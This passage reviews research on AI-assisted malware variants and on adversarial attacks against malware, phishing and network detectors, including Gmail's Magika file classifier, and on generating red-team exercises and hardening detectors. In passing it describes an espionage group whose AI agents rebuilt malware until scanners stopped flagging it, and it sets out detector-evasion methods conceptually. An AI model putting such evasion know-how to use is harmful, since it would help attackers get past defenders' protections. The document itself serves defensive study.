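Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026), in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, reported a much worse result for defenders. Their classifier uses a map of which functions in an Android program call which others, and a numerical description of each function's code. It correctly classified about 95% of ordinary test programs, but only 34% of the 100 test programs that a language model had rewritten. Even on rewritten versions of programs from its training data, its accuracy was only 48%. Tran and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Akil and colleagues, in which rewritten malware succeeded against a machine-learning detector in up to 91% of attempts.

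A signature can catch every variant while a classifier fails on two in three, because they depend on different features of the program. The signature works as long as one short piece of text survives the rewriting. The classifier uses the whole program, so changes spread across many functions can alter its output even if that text is still there. Akil's 91% is likewise the best result against a particular detector and may not carry over to another.

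The definition of an escape also differs. Tran's classifier assigns programs to malware families, and the study counts a wrong family as an error. An antivirus product that mistook one kind of malware for another would still block it. The 34% therefore does not mean that the other 66% of the rewritten programs would have reached a victim's phone.

The sample of 100 programs also limits what one can conclude, because sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%. More importantly, Tran and colleagues never ran the rewritten programs, which was a sensible precaution, but it leaves unknown how many still worked. They used a model with 3.8 billion parameters for the rewriting, and in Hortea's experiment the apparent variety in small models' output came largely from broken code. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect programs that could no longer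 do harm. Tran and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and do not claim that it represents every kind of rewriting.

Another result from the same study suggests that language models are only part of the problem. Tran and colleagues also tested the classifier on a separate collection of real Android programs that differed from its training data but had not been rewritten by AI, and its accuracy was about 58%. Ordinary variation alone had thus greatly reduced its accuracy, as one would expect when training data ages. Adding generated variants to the training data raised accuracy on the rewritten programs, but only to 44% at best.

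Complete antivirus products tend to do better than a classifier on its own, though the evidence comes from adversarial examples, not language-model rewriting. *PhantomCall* (2026) tested more than 5,000 altered programs on four antivirus engines and describes a four- to fivefold gap, which it attributes to the products checking each file with several methods. Products also differ greatly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used VirusTotal, a service that at the time scanned each file with 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products resisted the altered malware well, while certain others missed many samples fairly consistently. A variant that evades one hospital's antivirus can therefore still be detected by the product another hospital uses.

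### Watching what a program does

Rewritten ransomware still has to encrypt files, so rewriting alone should not defeat a detector that watches for mass encryption. But some files may be encrypted before the detector raises an alert.

Security teams can see a program's behaviour earlier by first running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates an ordinary computer. The sandbox logs the files the program opens, the settings it changes and the connections it makes. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) explains that some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly when it finds them. The paper presents a countermeasure in which a language model writes rules that interfere with those checks. In known malware families, this exposed behaviour that ordinary sandbox runs had missed.

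*Trident* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads a report of what a malicious program did, picks out the suspicious actions and writes rules to detect them. This could shorten the time between a new variant's appearance and a defence against it. However, some of the rules had very high false-positive rates, and the researchers warn that using the model's output without selection gives poor results. A hospital that installed such rules unchecked would be in the same position as the hypothetical team with 5,009 alerts, or a worse one.

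Watching behaviour is also less useful against an intruder whose actions look like normal work. In June 2026 an attacker logged in to a company's network with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script to map its users and computers. The security firm Huntress recovered the script. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that it was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" and printed its results in too many colours. It also still contained a placeholder server name. Traditional signatures were ineffective against the script because it was a one-off. Yet the rest of the intrusion followed a familiar pattern, and the attacker took the data out with legitimate cloud tools. A detector would have had to notice that this account did not usually survey the whole network, which is harder than spotting mass encryption.

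### AI-written malware in real incidents

The most reassuring figures come from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched its customers' records for them. Only 12 had appeared on customers' machines, and the company's products raised alerts for all 12. The others were mostly researchers' demonstrations, samples organisations had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with a famous AI product's name on it. Unit 42 concludes that AI affects how attackers write code but not how the code behaves, so existing detection methods still work.

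In one of the 12, several detection methods made up for each other's failures. A malicious installer was disguised as a recipe application and carried a valid digital signature from a registered company, which at first kept static checks from flagging it. Behavioural analysis then showed that the signer was unusual and that the contents looked packed or encrypted, and a sandbox run confirmed that the program was malicious. The installer was found at more than 50 organisations, but according to Unit 42 it never ran successfully on a protected machine.

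But the search was poorly suited to finding variants. Unit 42 looked for each sample by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any character in the file changes. If a gang generated a new version for every victim, each version would have a different hash, and a search for the known hashes would miss them all. We can therefore infer little from the low count of 12 about how common such malware is. The alerts are also weak evidence, because the collection could not have included malware that no one had recognised.

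Some of the 12 also had only a loose connection to AI. Most were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research groups believe its developers wrote partly with a language model. At least one of the others was included only because it had arrived alongside AI-branded bait. The records from customers' machines end in June 2025, before the improvement in models that began that November. Unit 42 was also assessing products that its parent company sells. The results are still good evidence that conventional products could catch the early AI-assisted malware that researchers already knew about.

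A newer kind of malware queries a language model while running. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case from September and CAIRN, an open-source framework that Cisco's Talos research group designed to find malware that uses AI. Such malware may vary its behaviour as well as its code, which would weaken the argument that behaviour stays the same. But it must either include a model or contact one over the network, which gives defenders something extra to look for.

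In the most worrying case, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an espionage group routinely used AI agents to check whether security products flagged its malware. Anthropic links the group to Russia. When a product flagged the malware, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Such a group once needed weeks of work, or at least some of its programmers' attention, to get around a new signature. Anthropic argues that capable attackers may now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats this account without adding a separate source. Anthropic could observe how the group used its models, but it gives no figures for how long the rebuilt programs stayed undetected on victims' machines.

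One signature caught all of Hortea's versions, but Claude wrote them without learning which ones a detector had recognised, or by what. The espionage group had that kind of information and acted on it, so a signature that works perfectly when released might soon stop working. Attackers can also test their programs against behavioural detectors, but a failed test is harder to fix there because the behaviour that raises the alert is often what the malware was written to do.

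## Whether adversarial examples defeat detectors in use

Researchers have misled a neural network that Gmail was using to screen attachments, so adversarial examples can defeat at least one part of a detector in use. There is far less evidence that criminals do the same. Many of the most striking experiments altered only the lists of numbers that represent files and never produced a malicious file, and some detectors reveal almost nothing that would help an outsider learn how to evade them.

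### From images to malware

An adversarial example is made deliberately to mislead a classifier, whereas a rewritten malware variant may do so by luck. Suppose a classifier f gives a list of numbers x its correct label y. An altered list x + δ is an adversarial example if its correct label is still y but f gives it a different one, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. Researchers usually also limit the alteration δ, for instance by letting no number change by more than a small amount ε. With a malware detector, the correct label is "malicious" and the attacker wants "harmless".

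The idea dates from 2013 and developed in work on image classifiers, where the limit on δ keeps the altered picture looking the same to a person. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that this reason for a limit doesn't apply to malware. Nobody decides whether a program is malicious by looking at its bytes, and a file with a thousand altered bytes is still malware if it still does its damage. An attacker can therefore change much more than in a picture, but the altered program has to run, and one wrong byte can be enough to stop it from opening.

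Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, state this requirement mathematically. Let φ be the step that turns a real file z into the numbers x = φ(z), which the detector f classifies. The attacker normally cannot edit x, so they have to apply a transformation T to the file itself that makes f classify φ(T(z)) as "harmless". The attacker must be able to carry out T automatically, and the new file must still do what the old one did. It should also look genuine to a person inspecting it, and the deception must survive any clean-up that software performs before classification. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run tests and accept a file that passes them.

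It is easy to compute the numbers from a file, but usually hard to find a file that produces a given list of numbers. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Some lists match no file or event at all. For example, no network connection consists of ten packets with an average size of 100 bytes and a total size of 500 bytes. Even when a matching program could exist, the attacker may be unable to build it, because editing a program to change one number tends to change others. Pierazzi and colleagues call these other changes side-effect features and write them as η. An attacker who tries to change the list x by δ gets x + δ + η, and usually can't predict η, which may make the file look more or less malicious.

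Two theorems relate the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier reads, to the problem space of real files. By the first, a working adversarial file can exist only if there is also an adversarial list of numbers that respects the limits on real files. By the second, such a list guarantees a working file only under a further condition, which is met if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value. This is roughly true of the pixels in an image, but rarely of software. The first theorem is also useful to a defender, because if no adversarial list exists within those limits, no adversarial file exists for that classifier.

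### MalGAN

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) describes MalGAN, the best-known system for generating adversarial malware examples. MalGAN represented each program as 160 yes-or-no values, each recording whether the program called a particular system function, and never produced any actual malware.

MalGAN was designed for an attacker who knows which features a detector uses but not how it works internally. Its generator takes a malicious program's feature list and some random numbers, and outputs an altered list. The random numbers let it alter the same program in many ways. A second network, the substitute detector, learns to imitate the real detector from its verdicts. The generator needs this substitute because it learns from gradients, and an outsider cannot obtain the real detector's gradients. As the imitation improves, altered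 lists that mislead the substitute become more likely to mislead the real detector too.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on five kinds of classifier and on a detector that combined their votes. Before the attack, these detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the malicious programs in the test set. Afterwards, none caught more than 0.2%. When MalGAN and the detectors were trained on separate sets of programs, the highest detection rate was still about 2%. Hu and Tan also claimed that retraining a detector on the generated examples would help little. This is plausible within their set-up, since an attacker can retrain the generator whenever the defender updates the detector.

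The fall to nearly zero was measured on lists of functions. MalGAN only changed a "no" to a "yes", on the reasoning that removing a function might break the program while adding an irrelevant one would not. But Hu and Tan did not build the programs that the new lists describe, so the experiment could not show whether such programs would run, or what side effects building them would have. The experiment also made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the detector labelled the generated lists directly during training. A commercial product accepts only files, so a real attacker would have to build a working program for every query.

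Much of the field had the same gap for some years. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in the six years before theirs. Only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of those changed only the features that represent a program, not the program itself. Among the attacks that did change real programs, they found that some left traces that simple checks could detect, and that one had a high failure rate, which might mean it had damaged the programs.

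Pierazzi and colleagues then built their own attack using Android malware and tested it on a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It misled DREBIN, a well-regarded research classifier, and a version of DREBIN that other researchers had hardened against such attacks. Producing one adversarial app took a few minutes on average, and they concluded that criminals could realistically sell adversarial malware as a service. The inverse-mapping problem therefore makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. However, they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier. DREBIN also examines apps without running them, so an app that misleads it may still be detectable from its behaviour when run.

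### The file classifier in Gmail

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, tested a system that people rely on. The Gmail team gave permission in advance.

Running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. Gmail therefore looks for known signatures first, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One tool it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of each file. Google reported that Magika's greater accuracy let it send 11% more files to specialised scanners. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but if it misidentifies a PDF, the file may go to a scanner that wasn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

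Google had also published Magika, and Gmail used the same version at the time, so an attacker could download the model and compute its gradients. The researchers first measured how easily they could mislead Magika with altered files that did not have to work, then repeated the test on files in seven common formats that had to stay valid. They also tested what would happen if Gmail's model differed from the published one.

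| What the attacker has | Must the file stay valid? | Bytes changed | Files that Magika misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact model | No | 5 | 90% |
| The exact model | Yes | 13 | 90% |
| One separately trained copy | No | 10 | 35% |
| Many copies, against the new defence | No | 50 | 20% |

Keeping the files valid made the attack only slightly harder, whereas the inverse-mapping problem might suggest a much larger effect. Magika reads a file's bytes directly, so its feature space is close to the real file, and many formats contain bytes that an attacker can change without affecting what the file does.

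The 90% is the share of files whose type Magika got wrong, not the share of malware that got through Gmail. For the whole system, Nasr and colleagues describe a single demonstration, in which Gmail delivered a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise. Preparing it to pass Gmail's other file checks made it less likely to open on a recipient's computer, though it did open on one version of Linux. They checked that the malicious function survived in the files used for this demonstration, but not exhaustively in every format. The demonstration shows that one small component can cause the whole chain to fail, but not how often this would happen.

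The researchers then tried several defenses. Training a new private version of Magika cut the attack's success rate to 35%, but an attacker could regain much of the lost success by training several copies and looking for changes that misled all of them. Training on adversarial examples helped only against small changes and reduced accuracy. The researchers finally chose to scramble the bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. An attacker can still train copies, as the researchers did with 512 in their test, but without the key the copies resemble the real classifier much less. The attack's measured success rate fell to 20%, and some of that may be ordinary classifier mistakes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed it in Gmail before the paper appeared.

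An attacker who obtained the key, or who could make a very large number of queries, might still succeed. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system. The field's record seems to justify that modest aim. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade of slow progress even on simplified problems, and argues that the shift to language models has made matters worse. Attackers can also mislead detectors based on language models, as *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found with four systems that look for flaws in source code.

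### Why network detectors are harder to mislead

Gmail's published model gave attackers an exact copy to work on. elShehaby and Matrawy stress that outsiders normally have neither a copy of a company's network intrusion detector nor access to its decisions. They first posted this argument in June 2023 and revised it in March 2026.

They also describe the constraints on an attacker who alters real traffic. Some features, such as the reply from the attacked machine, are outside the attacker's control. Others can take only a few values, and the receiving computer rejects a packet with an incorrect length in its header. An attacker who alters the content of a packet may remove the instruction that made it an attack. Unlike a person who alters an image, the attacker often doesn't know which features the detector computes, and so can't tell which changes it would detect.

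elShehaby and Matrawy did find three approaches in recent research that were partly practical, and saw a catch in each. An attacker can alter traffic blindly, but this may make it easier to detect. An attacker can try to infer the detector's reactions from indirect signs, which are unreliable and take a long stay on the network to collect. Or the attacker can train a copy of the detector, but the study that did this assumed access to half of the target's training data. The two researchers still think that these approaches could become dangerous.

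They also tested whether attacks still work after a detector is retrained. They used three network detectors that learned from new data every day, and assumed that the attacker somehow had the gradients. Attacks computed from one day's version sharply reduced that version's accuracy. Against the same attacks, the next day's versions of all three detectors were more than 90% accurate, even though the retraining had included no adversarial examples. An attacker who needs a day or two to prepare would therefore be working from an outdated model.

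The Gmail results are a reason for caution about that conclusion. When attacks computed on one copy of Magika were used against a separately trained one, 35% still worked, and more succeeded when the attacker used several copies. elShehaby and Matrawy tested attacks computed from one outdated version at a time. They used three days of a single dataset from 2018 and altered only feature lists, so their experiment shows that retraining can help, but not that it would stop an attacker who prepared for it.

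In May 2026 the same two researchers published *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which compared about 2,200 configurations of network intrusion detector and found that simple ones resisted attacks best. Attacks that made severe alterations succeeded less than 30% of the time against a neural network with one hidden layer and 30 features, but more than half the time against deeper networks with all 123 features, even after those had trained on adversarial examples. The small network also classified ordinary traffic almost perfectly.

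Part of this advantage may not hold against other attacks. The paper attributes some of it to a component whose gradient is often exactly zero, which gives the attacker no direction for altering the input. This hinders attackers who compute gradients on that network, but perhaps not those who work out the alterations on another network and then apply them to this one. The paper also assumed that the attacker had full access to the detector and its features. Its argument that such attacks are impractical relies on earlier work, including some by the same authors, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

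### When an example misleads a second model

An adversarial example "transfers" if it was made to mislead one model and also misleads another. An outsider who cannot see inside a detector gains from practising on a copy only if the examples transfer. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, measured transfer between two very different malware classifiers. The copy was a small neural network, and the target was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

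Alevcan and colleagues compared an attack that takes a single step along the copy's gradient with one that takes ten smaller steps and corrects its course each time. The target misclassified at most 52.9% of the examples from the single-step attack and at most 45.2% of those from the more careful ten-step attack. They explain that the longer search adapts to peculiarities of the copy that the target doesn't share, while the single step follows a rough direction that misleads both.

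The ten-step alterations were also about a fifth smaller on average, but size seems to explain little of the gap, at least at the level where the published figures allow a rough comparison. The largest ten-step alterations were about the same size overall as the single-step alterations that produced the 52.9%, and they still reached only 45.2%.

The 52.9% includes every error, even those the target would have made anyway. Before any attack, it misclassified 11.8% of the test files. The share of malicious files it detected is a better measure, and that fell from 89% to 48%. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than with MalGAN, which reduced detection to near zero.

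Even that figure is probably too high for real files. Alevcan and colleagues call their result an upper bound because they altered feature lists without turning them into working programs. They describe the attack as needing no access to the target, but the copy was trained on the target's verdicts on thousands of files. A criminal could collect such verdicts from an antivirus product, but not usually from a network detector. The study also tested only one pair of small, purpose-built models, so it can't establish how well examples transfer between commercial products.

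Together with the Gmail study, this suggests that the attacker's chance of success depends mostly on how closely the copy resembles the target. An exact copy made success almost certain. With a separately trained copy of the same design, attacks that changed ten bytes worked about a third of the time, and training more copies raised that rate. Attacks built on copies without the secret key worked poorly, even with hundreds of copies.

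### What real attackers have been seen to do

For their position paper on real attackers and gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of incidents and also obtained data from a security company. The data came from a commercial phishing detector that applied deep learning to websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to sort by hand. The great majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small group of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

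These pages misled a modern detector without gradients, which supports the claim that attackers choose the working method that takes the least effort. They are weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A fully successful adversarial example would have been confidently labelled "harmless" and never reached the experts. In the 2026 experiments on network detectors, attacks on the deeper networks produced such confident errors. Apruzzese and colleagues called for research on the forensics of adversarial examples to find out whether real attackers use gradients.

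Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest where teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Among the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave any cost in money.

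Their third case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block most attacks, partly without machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because Facebook delays its response and bases it on several layers, a blocked spammer cannot easily tell what in the message led to the block.

Nasr and colleagues accept this account of how attackers choose, and agree that real attackers have very rarely used gradients to do harm. They present Gmail as an exception, where an adversarial example was the easier option because misleading a small router took much less effort than misleading the specialised scanner behind it. Other security systems probably contain similar components that their owners may not think of as targets.

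If such attacks are rare, hardening a detector against them may not be worthwhile. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris calculate when it is. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary detector, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. They assume that the ordinary detector misses every adversarial input, that the hardened one is equally accurate on adversarial and other inputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. Ignoring the cost of training, hardening is then worthwhile only if z is less than A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% adversarial inputs, hardening must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

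On a network where only 10 events in a million are adversarial, the permitted loss shrinks to about a thousandth of a point. But if a missed attack does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary error, the permitted loss rises to about 0.94 points. The decision for a hospital such as Eastmere General would therefore depend on the rate of adversarial inputs and the harm from missing one, neither of which it is likely to know. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should look first at measures outside the model, except where attacks are frequent or especially harmful.

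### How examples made for testing could be exploited

When defenders generate adversarial examples for their own tests, the simplest risk is that a criminal copies them. How much this would help the criminal depends on what the defender has released. A list of numbers is of little use without a program to match it. A working file can do harm, but once it is public, antivirus companies can write a signature for that exact file. Code that generates examples is more useful to a criminal because it can produce new ones after each signature is written.

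Some researchers have restricted access to their code because of this fear. Pierazzi and colleagues shared theirs only through a private repository. Nasr and colleagues withheld theirs so that attackers could not use it in malware campaigns, though universities may ask for it. Neither group was responding to a known case of misuse. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose material was mostly old tricks, published screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages and the contest entries.

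The second risk is that an example made to test one product also gets past another. This happened in the Gmail and random-forest experiments, and the VirusTotal tests described earlier found that certain antivirus products repeatedly missed altered malware that most leading products caught. A company that publishes an example after fixing its own detector may therefore expose the customers of a slower competitor. A related problem affects organisations that route files with the published Magika model. Gmail now has a secret key, but an organisation without its own key still depends on a model that any attacker can download. Laboratory results can't show whether criminals have taken advantage of transfer in this way.

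The third risk concerns training data, because security companies and researchers collect samples from many of the same places. Hu and Tan assumed that attackers and antivirus companies would have overlapping data if both used public sources, and Nasr and colleagues gathered 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub to train their copies of Magika. If adversarial test files enter such a collection labelled "harmless", every detector later trained on it may learn the same mistake. If the files are labelled correctly, they could improve those detectors but still distort later tests, since a detector that has already seen the published examples will look more resistant than it is.

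Contamination of this kind is feared, but Raff and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, that found no real-life examples. The best-known case they give of people corrupting a system that learned from them is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages. Those users did not need gradients or adversarial examples. The survey covered deliberate attacks, so it would not have picked up test files that entered a shared collection by accident. A company whose detector had learned from a few hundred mislabelled files might never find out.

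## Whether generated attacks improve defence

People who argue for sharing attack generators assume that working with their output makes defenders stronger. So far, the clearest benefit is that preparing an exercise or drafting a detection rule takes much less time. Evidence of stronger defence is less consistent. Detectors trained on generated attacks resist similar attacks, but sometimes hardly any others. A trial at a large exercise in Singapore measured participants' opinions of generated scenarios, not how well they defended a network afterwards.

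### From a description to a working exercise

In a cyber defence exercise, a red team carries out a prewritten attack on a practice network while blue teams try to detect it and recover from it. Experts spent up to 30 person-months writing two attack paths for a three-day scenario at the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise 2025 (CIDeX 2025) in Singapore, according to *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

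A language model can write a plausible scenario quickly, but the network it describes often won't run. In *AgentCyTE*, Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues (2025) had three models write configuration files for an emulator, a program that imitates a whole network. On the first attempt, only 17% to 28% of the files were usable, depending on the model. Some broke the emulator's format, while others lacked the routing that machines need to reach one another or included services that did not work. When sent the error message, the model tended to repeat the same repair whether or not it had helped, so the researchers made it propose several explanations for each error and try a different fix for each. After up to six rounds of five fixes, 84% to 94% of the files written from scratch were usable, as were 95% to 99% of small edits to an existing scenario.

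A network can load without errors and still be useless as an exercise. *ScenarioForge*, by Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026), who also worked on AgentCyTE, treats everything the model writes as a proposal to be checked. Suppose Eastmere General's security team wants a scenario in which an intruder starts on a supplier's computer, takes over the appointment system and finds a password there that opens the patient database. The model fills in the rest, such as the number of machines and the connections between them. Conventional software then looks up each item in a catalogue of components that the practice range can run. If the model has proposed a database version that isn't in the catalogue, the process stops with an error. The software also checks the order of the steps, because the intruder must find the password before using it. The team then sees a preview, and the software runs the same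 checks on any change the team makes.

The software builds the network in an isolated range only after that. It then confirms that the machines and services are running, that the planted files are in place, and that connections fail where they should. The appointment system must be able to reach the patient database, but if the supplier's computer could also reach it, participants could skip the part of the attack that the exercise was meant to practise.

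Acosta and colleagues built 226 scenarios with 867 steps, using only components from a catalogue they had already validated, which helps explain why all of them passed. For many steps, the software also checked only that everything a participant would need was in place, without carrying out the attack. In a separate test of 50 requests, two models working inside the system produced a buildable network every time. A leading model used directly produced 41, and only after the researchers had supplied the required structure, vocabulary and guidance on components. The tests differ, but 41 out of 50 is far better than the first attempts of a year earlier, so newer models probably need fewer corrections. A trainer would still need the checks to identify the nine networks that failed.

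### The trial at CIDeX 2025

AEGIS, which Tung and colleagues built for the Singapore Armed Forces, starts from an existing practice network. The one at CIDeX 2025 had 46 hosts, including 30 Windows workstations and 11 servers. Because the organisers own the network, they can give AEGIS full access to every machine, which a real intruder would not have. AEGIS lists the installed software, looks up published flaws and tries the corresponding attacks one at a time. It then searches for a sequence of attacks that leads to a goal the organisers set, running each step on the practice network. An independent check on the target machine confirms whether an individual attack worked, so a model's incorrect report of success does not count.

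Tung and colleagues tried two existing agents on the same network without giving them full access. The agents found possible weaknesses but never got from one machine to another. They used a model from September 2025, and newer models may do better. AEGIS reduced the preparation from months to days, although people still had to choose among the generated paths and prepare them for the exercise.

Six blue teams each faced two human-written scenarios and one from AEGIS, without knowing which was which. The next day, participants filled in a 12-item questionnaire on perceived learning, engagement, believability and challenge. Of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario, 75 gave usable answers. On all four measures, the average ratings of the AEGIS and human-written scenarios differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Tung and colleagues treated ratings as equivalent if they differed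 by less than half a standard deviation, and the differences stayed well under that limit even after allowing for sampling error.

Organisers could therefore probably replace some human-written scenarios with generated ones without participants feeling that they had learned less. The ratings measured how much participants believed they had learned, which does not show whether they became better defenders. The trial also compared generated scenarios only with human-written ones, so the ratings could have been equal even if neither kind had improved anyone's skills.

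The attackers took over 11 and 28 hosts in the human-written scenarios, compared with three and four in those from AEGIS. The AEGIS scenarios also included no ways for the intruder to keep access to the network, and they relied heavily on published software flaws, which one of the human-written scenarios did not use at all. A team that trained only on AEGIS scenarios would get little practice at stopping an attack that spreads to many machines at once. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attack paths may be enough for training, since the extra techniques did not raise the ratings. But participants may also be poor judges of what an exercise left out, and a questionnaire can't show which explanation is right.

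A better test would train some teams on generated scenarios and others on human-written ones, then give all of them an unfamiliar attack and record how much of it they detected and how quickly. One existing tool that could help is the platform described in *ACTING* (2026), which connects practice ranges at different organisations and automatically scores trainees' actions during an exercise.

The most direct evidence of a defensive benefit is that, before the exercise, AEGIS found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the organisers had not intended. A hospital that found such mistakes in its own network could correct them, and this benefit would not depend on whether its staff enjoyed the exercise.

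### Training detectors on generated attacks

The standard way to harden a classifier with generated attacks is adversarial training, which solves this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here x is a program in the training data, described by its features, and y is its correct label. The classifier f has adjustable numbers θ, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could make without breaking the program. The inner part of the formula picks the altered version with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts θ to make the average (E) of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Engineers alternate between the two steps because each adjustment changes which versions are worst. They can rarely find the true maximum, so they use the worst version that an attack program finds.

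Hu and Tan argued in the MalGAN paper that retraining would help little because the attacker could retrain too. Recent results are more encouraging, at least when the attacker's methods are known. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android malware classifiers over 15 rounds, using an attack program that learns from experience which alterations work. The program then succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, even with full access to the classifiers. An older attack program not used in the training succeeded 16.3% of the time. When the researchers hardened the classifiers with the older program instead, it still succeeded 35.6% of the time and the newer one 62.4%.

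Results differed widely between the models included in these averages. The hardened random forest failed against fewer than 4% of attacks from either program, while one neural network still failed against 51% of attacks from the older program.

The hardening also made the classifiers worse at ordinary malware detection, lowering their average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct. One classifier's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while another's was unaffected. F1 does not separate missed malware from false alarms, so a hospital could not use it to tell how many more alerts its analysts would have to read.

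In an Android study published in November 2026, Tran and colleagues found smaller gains, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary programs. When they added variants generated by a language model to the training data, their classifier's accuracy on rewritten versions of unfamiliar programs rose from 34% to at most 44%. Accuracy rose from 48% to as much as 70% on rewritten versions of programs from the training data, and from about 58% to 64% on real programs unlike the training data. Across four classifier designs, the change in accuracy on ordinary test programs ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.9.

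It is less clear how much of this came from the language model. A much cruder method, which randomly deletes functions from the map that represents each program, raised accuracy on unfamiliar rewritten programs to 39%, a gain about half as large as the best one. The test used only 100 such programs, so the best gain amounts to ten more correct answers, some of which could be luck. The language model's variants had a clearer advantage when Tran and colleagues adapted a trained classifier to new malware with only a few labelled examples. The variants improved accuracy, while random deletion lowered it by up to 12 points, probably because the damaged maps misled the classifier. This study used different language models to generate the training and test variants, which makes the gains more credible.

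### Why the protection may not carry over

Adversarial training depends on Δ(x), the defender's guess about what attackers can do. Even a correct guess is of limited use if the attack program explores the possible alterations poorly. In the REPLICANT experiments, both attack programs could make the same alterations, but the older one kept using the same few. Classifiers trained against the older program learned to resist those alterations but remained vulnerable to most of the others.

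Hardening is less effective when the defender fails to anticipate some of the alterations an attacker can make. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the available alterations. Attacks limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attacks that could use all of them succeeded 91.3% of the time.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that training a Windows malware detector against one kind of attack did not protect it against another. One attack altered the feature lists and had full access to the model. The other altered real programs and saw only the detector's scores. Before hardening, the attack on feature lists always succeeded and the attack with real programs succeeded 13% of the time. Training against each attack cut its success rate to as little as 3.2% for altered lists and 5.1% for altered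 programs. Detectors hardened with altered lists were no better protected against altered programs, and those hardened with altered programs remained fully vulnerable to altered lists.

A detector hardened using only feature lists, which are easier to generate than working programs, may do very well in a study yet be no safer against actual files. More training data does not always help either. When the researchers also altered the older programs in the training data, the attack's success rate with real programs fell further, from 5.1% to 3.2%, but the detector's accuracy on malware dropped by 32% to 44%.

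The guess is even harder with new malware. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that defenders have few samples early in a campaign, so the altered versions they make from those samples will be less varied. This is also when a hospital most needs its detector to recognise the next version.

Hardening can also wear off, because classifiers need regular updates to keep up with new apps. McFadden and colleagues followed the seven classifiers over three years of apps and compared several ways of updating them each month.

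| Training | F1 on ordinary apps over three years | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary, updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly with ordinary apps | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly with ordinary and altered apps | 49.0 | 0.6% |

A company that hardened its classifier once and then went back to normal updates would gradually lose part of the protection. Including altered apps in each update prevented this with little loss of accuracy. However, the lowest attack success rates make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attack program in this test had learned its methods beforehand and did not adapt to the hardened classifiers. In the earlier experiment, where it could adapt, it succeeded 9.9% of the time.

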